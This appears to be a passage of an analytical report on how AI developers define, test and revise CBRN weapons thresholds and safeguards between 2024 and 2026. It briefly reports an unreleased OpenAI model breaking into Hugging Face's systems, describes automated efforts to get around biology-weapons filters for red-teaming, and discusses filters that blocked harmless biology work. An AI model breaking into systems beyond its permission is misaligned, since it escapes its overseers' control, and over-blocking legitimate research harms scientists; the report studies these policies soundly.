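Google DeepMind still treats CBRN weapons as a single area of risk in its April 2026 framework, with the same low- to medium-resourced attacker for all four kinds. It acknowledges some difference between them when it gives its reasons for protecting model weights, which include the difficulty of defending against "certain CBRN threats". Amazon also has a single threshold for "a CBRN weapon" of any kind.

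A single threshold for all these weapons is simple, and including ones that novices cannot make has little downside. Any one type of weapon can trigger Amazon's threshold, so in practice the easiest one determines when safeguards begin. Google DeepMind's critical level requires additional expected harm, so it already accounts for the difficulty of getting materials. Even excellent advice about nuclear weapons would add hardly any expected harm if the attackers had no fissile material.

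Keeping all four weapon categories also matches the law, since California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code both refer to CBRN risks. A company with a narrower threshold has to deal with the remaining risks elsewhere. Anthropic leaves the legal definitions to a separate compliance document. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for the Californian and European rules, again uses CBRN tiers. The difference between the legal and company thresholds matters most for radiological weapons. The Californian law covers an incident that causes more than a billion dollars in damage, even if nobody dies, and contamination could plausibly do that much damage long before it reached OpenAI's own standard of hundreds of billions.

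The argument from unknown paths is that developers may be wrong about what limits an attacker. A future model might find an easier way around a materials barrier, or help a group hide its work. A company that has removed a weapon from its framework has less reason to look for these capabilities.

However, a threshold that nobody can test offers little protection, and it may lead the public to think a company has ruled out a danger that it has only listed. A single description of the attacker also cannot suit every weapon. A model's nuclear advice could greatly help a state without helping a novice at all, so a company whose only CBRN threshold is for weak attackers could list nuclear weapons and still miss the most plausible nuclear danger.

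The two kinds of risk may still need some of the same institutions. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI's effects on nuclear and biological weapons. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) says that the effects will differ but lead to "common governance problems". AI companies may be the first to see a new ability, but they need weapons specialists to judge whether it is a real danger. Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum where the two groups would decide together which abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Such a forum could cover all four kinds of weapon without using the same threshold for each.

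## From May 2025: models reach the novice tier

Until the spring of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had judged every model they released to be below their novice thresholds. Between May and August, they and Google DeepMind each released a model that they would not say was below the threshold. All three companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that a novice could make a weapon with their models, though none claimed to have shown that a novice could.

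### Tests that could not show a model was safe

Showing that a model falls short had already become difficult by the autumn of 2024. OpenAI had just released o1-preview, which it rated Medium because the model could help experts with planning. It did not rate it High, on the grounds that creating a threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". OpenAI was developing a practical test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released the model before finishing that test and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead.

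In October 2024 Luca Righetti argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that these tests did not support OpenAI's conclusion. He said they could support it only if they were clearly easier than coaching a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly failed them. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, o1-preview scored 81%, about as well as experts using Google (79%). On a test of tacit knowledge, a near-final version scored 69%, but OpenAI gave no expert score. The model did clearly worse than experts only on a test of planning DNA experiments (39% against 60%), where the experts had specialised software that the model lacked. Righetti wrote that he could not tell whether o1-preview met the definition of High, and that he did not know whether OpenAI could either.

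He also pointed out that a model's own score may understate what a person can do with it. On a set of written biology questions, GPT-4o on its own seemed to score close to zero, but it raised novices' scores from 20–30% to 50–70%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have changed the questions between the two measurements.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied to him, but its later tests addressed some of his points. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with a new model in July 2025, gives expert scores for the tacit-knowledge test. The experts' consensus answers scored 80%, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. If the questions were the same, o1-preview had already outscored at least four in five individual experts, much as Righetti suspected. OpenAI had also made the protocol questions open-ended and had 19 scientists with doctorates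 answer them. Every model did worse than the median expert on that harder version, so the earlier multiple-choice result had probably overstated o1-preview's ability.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need" for them and was still evaluating whether they were necessary. The decision was partly made in advance. Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need the safeguards, but it had improved on some weapons-related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to apply them to its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary, because it wanted them ready in time and expected to need practice with them.

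Anthropic uses rule-out tests, which are meant to show that a model is below a threshold, and rule-in tests, which are meant to show that it is above. Most of its tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually require trials with people and are much harder to run. The table gives the main results for Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic assessed alongside it.

| Test | Anthropic's marks | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
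|---|---|---|---|
| Written plans by people with the model, compared with internet only | Up to 2.8 times as good is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

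In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. This gain was within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company considered it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. That caution seems reasonable with such small groups. Every participant made critical errors, so none of the plans would have worked as written.

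The trial could show that a model was below the threshold, but it was badly suited to showing that one was above it. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, short of the fivefold upper mark. Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would also have been out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, since the largest possible gain was 75.

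Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one of the virology tasks. But the score on each task is the model's best result in five attempts, and a novice might not know which of the five to trust. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process. They also found errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

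Sonnet 4 stayed under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. It had scored between the two marks on both virology tasks, and Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation in that range. Anthropic took reassurance from the smaller gain in the planning trial and from Deloitte's view that Sonnet 4 was about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its "ruled out" conclusion therefore depended partly on its judgment about which evidence to believe.

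### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out long tasks. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. The company wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called treating it as High precautionary.

OpenAI based the decision on the trend across its models. Its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High. Each improvement since then looked minor, but OpenAI believed that such improvements could add up and take a model across the threshold. Considering the trend was a way to avoid what the Frontier Model Forum had called risk creep.

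The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on questions about fixing failed virology experiments. Specialists from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, and it answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. OpenAI also asked seven experts to use a version without safeguards for three to five hours each. They thought it could help people considerably, particularly graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skill and judgment, and that the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. They considered a resourceful, persistent novice the main danger.

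This evidence is stronger for people with some training than for novices. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the evidence would have fitted Medium at least as well as High, but the company had deleted Medium three months earlier. OpenAI could now either treat the model as High or leave it without a rating that required anything.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a social media post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't say for sure that the model enabled novices to cause severe harm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution other developers should copy. In August OpenAI treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High, "similarly to ChatGPT agent".

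### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level to warn that a model may be getting close. On 1 August 2025, its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons and that the company "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the critical level. Google DeepMind added safeguards, and its internal safety council reviewed a safety case for them before the launch.

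The decision rested mainly on the opinions of 15 experts, eight of them from inside the company. They worked through attack scenarios as a low-resourced attacker might, and estimated how much the model would raise the chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they thought the model gave substantial help in some parts of the process compared with searching the web. Outside testers were less impressed, noting errors that only someone with expert knowledge would spot.

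By November, Google DeepMind had revised its assessment of Deep Think. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that later analysis "confirmed" that the model had not reached the critical level, but does not describe that analysis. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold. Outside testers found that it might save time for technically trained users but gave little help to people with less training, and sometimes hindered them.

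Google DeepMind had replaced its threshold between the two assessments. Version 3.0 covered a wider range of actors but required additional expected harm at severe scale. The company called the new version "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Gemini 3 Pro may therefore have stayed below the alert threshold because the evidence had improved, the standard had become harder to meet, or both. Google DeepMind kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

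### Novices in a real laboratory

All three decisions relied on written tests and expert opinion. The largest public trial of novices doing the physical work was under way at the time, and its results appeared in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Righetti was one of the two senior authors.

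Most participants were undergraduates, and about a fifth studied the humanities or other subjects outside science. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together represent the practical work of producing a virus. They worked with a harmless stand-in. They received safety training and a lesson in using language models, but no protocols and no help from the staff, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

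Four of the 77 people who could use models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher completion rate. Because so few people finished, the trial had little power to detect an effect on completion of all three tasks.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The clearest sign of benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. People with models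 also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

Participants with models asked them for help about 23 times a day, but their confidence in the models fell during the trial. The models frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which fits the old argument that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

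Critics of the deskilling argument can point out that about 19 in 20 participants failed. But it is also striking that five people succeeded with only the internet, since Righetti had estimated that about 1% of STEM graduates could make a virus in a laboratory without AI. The trial's figure was higher partly because the organisers provided the equipment and participants didn't have to choose an agent, find suppliers or avoid attention.

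The upper end of the range is just below the 2.8-fold gain that Anthropic had called acceptable. By that standard, the mid-2025 models did not help novices enough with laboratory work to cross the threshold. A model might still add more risk overall by also improving planning. The trial included no experts, so it cannot show whether the models would have helped trained people more.

The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. A model that makes fewer mistakes about sequences and materials would remove one of the obstacles participants met, and people are getting better at using models. But if much of the remaining difficulty lies in handling equipment, more accurate text may not help much. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. Google DeepMind considered preliminary results from a Panoplia Laboratories trial when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro,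 but the trial it describes closely matches this one, so they are probably the same.

### From "can help" to "cannot be ruled out"

Companies had defined their novice thresholds by what a model can do, but in practice a model needed safeguards once the company could not show that it lacked the ability. Anthropic's policy already provided for this, requiring the higher standard for any model that reaches a threshold or that the company has "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it. Google DeepMind has since made "cannot rule out being at the CCL" a formal designation. OpenAI reached the same result by choosing to be cautious.

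This makes the quality of the tests as important as the wording of the threshold. Suppose a company considers an uplift of 10 percentage points significant, and a trial finds an uplift of 3 points. If the trial is accurate to within 8 points, the true figure could be 11, so the model needs safeguards. If it is accurate to within 3 points, the true figure is at most 6, so the same model doesn't need them. More accurate tests would therefore let companies release more capable models without safeguards.

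That holds only if the company admits how crude its tests are. Righetti criticized OpenAI for treating weak tests as evidence that o1-preview was below the threshold. The same tests would have justified safeguards if OpenAI had asked whether they ruled the ability out.

Companies have good reason to add safeguards before they know whether a model has crossed the threshold. Safeguards take time to build, a company can remove them if later tests are reassuring, and a missed danger could do far more harm than an unnecessary filter. But filters also block some legitimate biology. A company that adds them as a precaution also has less need to find out whether its model crossed the threshold, so the public learns that the company has safeguards but not how dangerous the model is.

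Precaution also reduces the gap left by the missing expert tiers. Models are likely to help trained people before novices, and will probably be doing so by the time a company can no longer rule out help to novices. Safeguards adopted at that point can protect against both groups. However, protection against trained people is a side effect that companies have not committed to, and more precise tests could remove it.

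### The models of 2026

Anthropic now mostly assumes that its strongest models have reached the novice tier, which it renamed CB-1 in 2026. In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", meaning help with weapons that already exist. This wording leaves open whether the model really has them. For Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model released a month earlier, Anthropic judged the uplift to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons to be "limited", but said it was uncertain. OpenAI likewise rated its biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 High.

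Much of the argument has moved to the next tier, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached this tier. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that conclusion, but as of September 2026 it knew of no new automated test for the tier since May.

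## 2026: the tiers above and below novices are redrawn

Once Anthropic and OpenAI treated their strongest models as past the novice tier, reaching it no longer led to new safeguards. Any further tightening depended on the other tiers and on what each tier required. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Google DeepMind revised its framework in April. Both companies left their description of the weaker attacker almost unchanged. OpenAI had apparently not replaced its Preparedness Framework by early December.

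### What Anthropic's novice threshold now requires

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 24 February, labels the novice threshold "non-novel" weapons production. The threshold still concerns models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" a chemical or biological weapon. The word "and" resolves an old inconsistency by requiring that the model also help with deployment. Read literally, the threshold no longer covers a model that helps a graduate produce a weapon but not use it. Anthropic also left out the attacker's funding, the one-year time limit and the 2023 baseline, which makes it less clear how the policy measures help to novices.

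The consequences of crossing the threshold changed more than its wording. In 2025 Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. For the novice tier, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using a model or by stealing it. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

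Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The argument is strongest where an attacker could switch to an equally capable model without safeguards. It is weaker for the novice tier as long as the other leading developers also protect their models, because each company's safeguards then still deny novices help they cannot easily get elsewhere.

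Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, for instance if it has a clear lead, or if all its closest competitors can show that they have contained the risk. But these promises cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Crossing either weapons threshold doesn't trigger them. Anthropic uses the same definition to decide when outsiders must review its Risk Reports, the assessments it now publishes every three to six months. A finding that a model falls below the upper weapons tier therefore doesn't automatically get an outside review.

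Two revisions in April softened this slightly. After readers pointed out unclear passages in version 3.0, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Version 3.2 allowed the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board to request an outside review.

### Arguments instead of lists

Earlier versions of the policy attached specific controls to each AI Safety Level. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its current protections, but it no longer lists controls for future levels because it now considers such lists "overly rigid". Instead, it specifies what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument must cover.

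A list can become outdated, and a company can complete every item without making anyone safer, whereas a company that has to make an argument must address the result. But an outsider can check whether a company requires two people to approve access to a model's weights much more easily than whether its argument is "strong". Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what makes a risk assessment good, and it would prefer third parties to judge. Outsiders can find Anthropic's own reasoning hard to follow too. Williams and Freund, in their GovAI commentary, had to guess why the threshold had become narrower.

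The change partly addresses a problem that the 2025 thresholds left open. Help to novices still triggers the lower tier, but the recommended argument covers "individual users and relatively small teams" regardless of their training. Once a model has crossed the novice threshold, a developer following the recommendation would therefore have to show that its safeguards also stop a virologist with a doctorate who wants to make a known weapon. But a model that helped only the virologist would still not cross the threshold.

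Much now depends on honest reporting. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes. In August 2026, according to The Next Web, it disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. It also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The disclosure suggests that the reporting duty has some force, but it came long after the problem began.

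### From expert teams to a missing specialist

Anthropic rewrote the tier above novices twice in 14 months.

| | Version 2.1, March 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.3, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | Moderately resourced state programmes | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates |
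| What the model must do | Substantially improve their weapons development | Significantly help them obtain and deploy a weapon | Replace a world-leading specialist, from designing a novel agent to deploying it |
| With what harm | Not stated in the threshold | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19 |

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps the novice threshold and the May wording of the upper threshold. The only reason Anthropic gave for the May revision was "to better track the threat model of concern".

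The revision made the threshold easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. A model that helps a team create a new agent about as harmful as COVID-19 can now count, whereas under version 3.0 it would not have, because the damage had to be far greater. But version 3.0 required only significant help, so a model that halved such a team's work but left one step that needed a leading specialist might have crossed the old threshold. It would probably not cross the new one.

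Anthropic now treats the scarcity of these specialists as the main barrier to novel weapons, and suggests there are perhaps hundreds of them. This resembles the argument from the number of potential attackers, applied to teams instead of individuals. If, hypothetically, 300 people had the expertise and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to join a weapons project, the chance that even one was willing would be about 26%, so most groups would find nobody. But a model that could do the specialist's work would be available to every group that got past its safeguards.

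The same reasoning leaves out teams that already have a specialist. A state laboratory with several leading experts might work three times as fast with a model's help. That speedup would have fitted the 2025 threshold, but it fits the new one poorly because the model wouldn't be replacing a missing expert. Anthropic says it is focusing on "the sorts of teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors", but doesn't explain why a state programme would be less realistic than a private one.

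The new threshold is also difficult to test. Researchers can test novice uplift by giving students harmless laboratory tasks, as Hong and colleagues did. To test whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, they would ideally compare teams that include such a specialist with teams that have only the model. If there are 300 such people, a trial with 30 specialists would need a tenth of them, and nobody could safely let the teams finish the work. Developers will have to rely on partial tests and expert opinion even more than they do for novices.

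Anthropic's plans fall further short of its recommendations for this tier than for novices. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most likely threats. It recommends that the industry go much further, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get reliable help from a model or steal it. That would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic says it expects to meet its own recommendation for novices, but doesn't say so for this tier.

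Anthropic has made some progress towards defending against stronger attackers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic marked the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. It hopes this will eventually keep it ahead of state-sponsored teams. However, outperforming bounty hunters is a much lower standard than withstanding a state, and Anthropic judged the result itself.

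### Google DeepMind adds a tier for smaller attacks

Google DeepMind changed its framework in the other direction. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, added a tracked capability level below its critical one, with no new threshold for experts or states.

| | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Low- to medium-resourced actors |
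| With what harm | Significant but not severe | Severe |
| Alert threshold to give early warning | No | Yes |
| Review of the remaining risk before release | Yes | Yes |
| Safety case | No | Yes |
| Recommended security | None specified | Level 2+ |

The tracked level involves less harm, but the attackers have the same skill and resources, as the Substack commentary on version 3.1 pointed out. In OpenAI's and Microsoft's older lists, by contrast, a different tier usually meant a different kind of user. Google DeepMind expects models to reach the tracked level first, presumably because a smaller attack requires less help.

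Google DeepMind gives no figures for "significant" or "severe". Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack might count as significant, and a pandemic would clearly be severe. If so, the new level suits chemical and radiological weapons better than the old one did, because few attacks with them would kill thousands. The new level may also reflect new laws such as California's, which covers disasters much smaller than a pandemic, but Google DeepMind does not give this as a reason.

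Google DeepMind describes its response as proportionate to the risk. A model at either level needs safeguards, tests of how well they work and approval from an internal governance body before general release. Only a model at the critical level also needs a safety case. The company now accepts the risk from a model below the critical level only if the model is also below the tracked level or goes through the review. Because the tracked level requires safeguards, it has become the company's lowest tier, and it still concerns relatively weak attackers.

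For the critical level, Google DeepMind raised its security recommendation from RAND's level 2 to "level 2+". The "+" adds measures such as background checks and simulated attacks to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. As before, Google DeepMind went no higher because it considers the actors who would gain most from the model unlikely to be capable of stealing it.

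The higher level gives some protection against the more capable thieves whom that reason overlooks, whereas Anthropic chose in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind may still accept less security than recommended if comparable public models are no better protected, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Under the second exception, it could publish a model that had reached the critical level.

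### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's novice threshold now appears in two documents, with almost the same wording but different tiers around it. In the Frontier Governance Framework it is Tier 2, above a tier for minor help to experts and below one for the most dangerous novel threats or full automation. In OpenAI's examples, a Tier 1 model may give step-by-step guidance, but some of its information is useful only to someone with the expertise to interpret it. Using a Tier 2 model is close to talking with a specialist, and it lets a non-specialist fix what has gone wrong.

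This partly restores the coverage of experts that OpenAI removed from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but only for "minor uplift". A model that made experts far more successful with known weapons, without helping novices, would provide too much uplift for Tier 1 but would not meet the definition of Tier 2. OpenAI considers the overall remaining risk before release, so it could still require safeguards for such a model. OpenAI says the tier system "quantifies" capabilities, but none of the CBRN tiers contains a number.

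The Preparedness Framework may change further. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 18 August it was rewriting the document. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it wanted the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and the security of research systems, during training as well as after release. It did not mention the biological threshold.

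Two weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the old framework, rating Astra Critical for cybersecurity. In late October OpenAI updated a different document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The April 2025 wording on novices therefore still seems to apply.

OpenAI's newest proposal would use a different kind of threshold. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and to prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.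 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning.

A perplexity limit would be easier to measure than a novice threshold, at least within one company. But it would not specify who might misuse a model or for what, so OpenAI would still need something like its weapons tiers to decide which requests to block. InfoCom also reports OpenAI's complaint that it had hurt its competitive position by pausing training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic had feared a similar problem when it separated its own plans from its recommendations.

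### Safeguards that affect scientists

Above the novice tier, the users a developer has to worry about are increasingly those it wants as customers. In 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It said it could not "assert that they intended harm" (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). In one case, a scientist was preparing a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily, and Anthropic found signs that the research was for a military body. Anthropic banned the accounts.

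The five cases show that Anthropic now has to judge skilled users, whom its lower threshold does not mention. But five cases that the company chose for being notable cannot show whether scientists are more dangerous than novices. Filters may have stopped novices before they did anything worth reporting, and a novice's clumsy questions may attract less attention than a professional's research plan.

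Anthropic said it had applied lighter rules to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Yet it had released Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out significant help to novices. If both judgments were right, models could help novices before they can help experts, the reverse of the order in OpenAI's first framework. The two judgments most likely concern different work. A novice may benefit from an explanation of something experts already know, whereas a scientist at the edge of a field needs help with something new. That supports placing novel weapons above the novice tier, but experts might still benefit from help with known ones.

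Stricter rules for skilled users hinder legitimate research, because they have to block questions that professionals ask in their ordinary work. A filter aimed at novices can instead block basic explanations that professionals rarely need. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they had been stopping too much harmless work. The safeguards still blocked dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

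Checking who users are could reduce that burden, and Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. A company can exclude most novices by asking for credentials, because they usually have no laboratory or employer to vouch for them. But the well-resourced team in Anthropic's upper tier includes recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes, and its credentials might look much like those of a legitimate customer.
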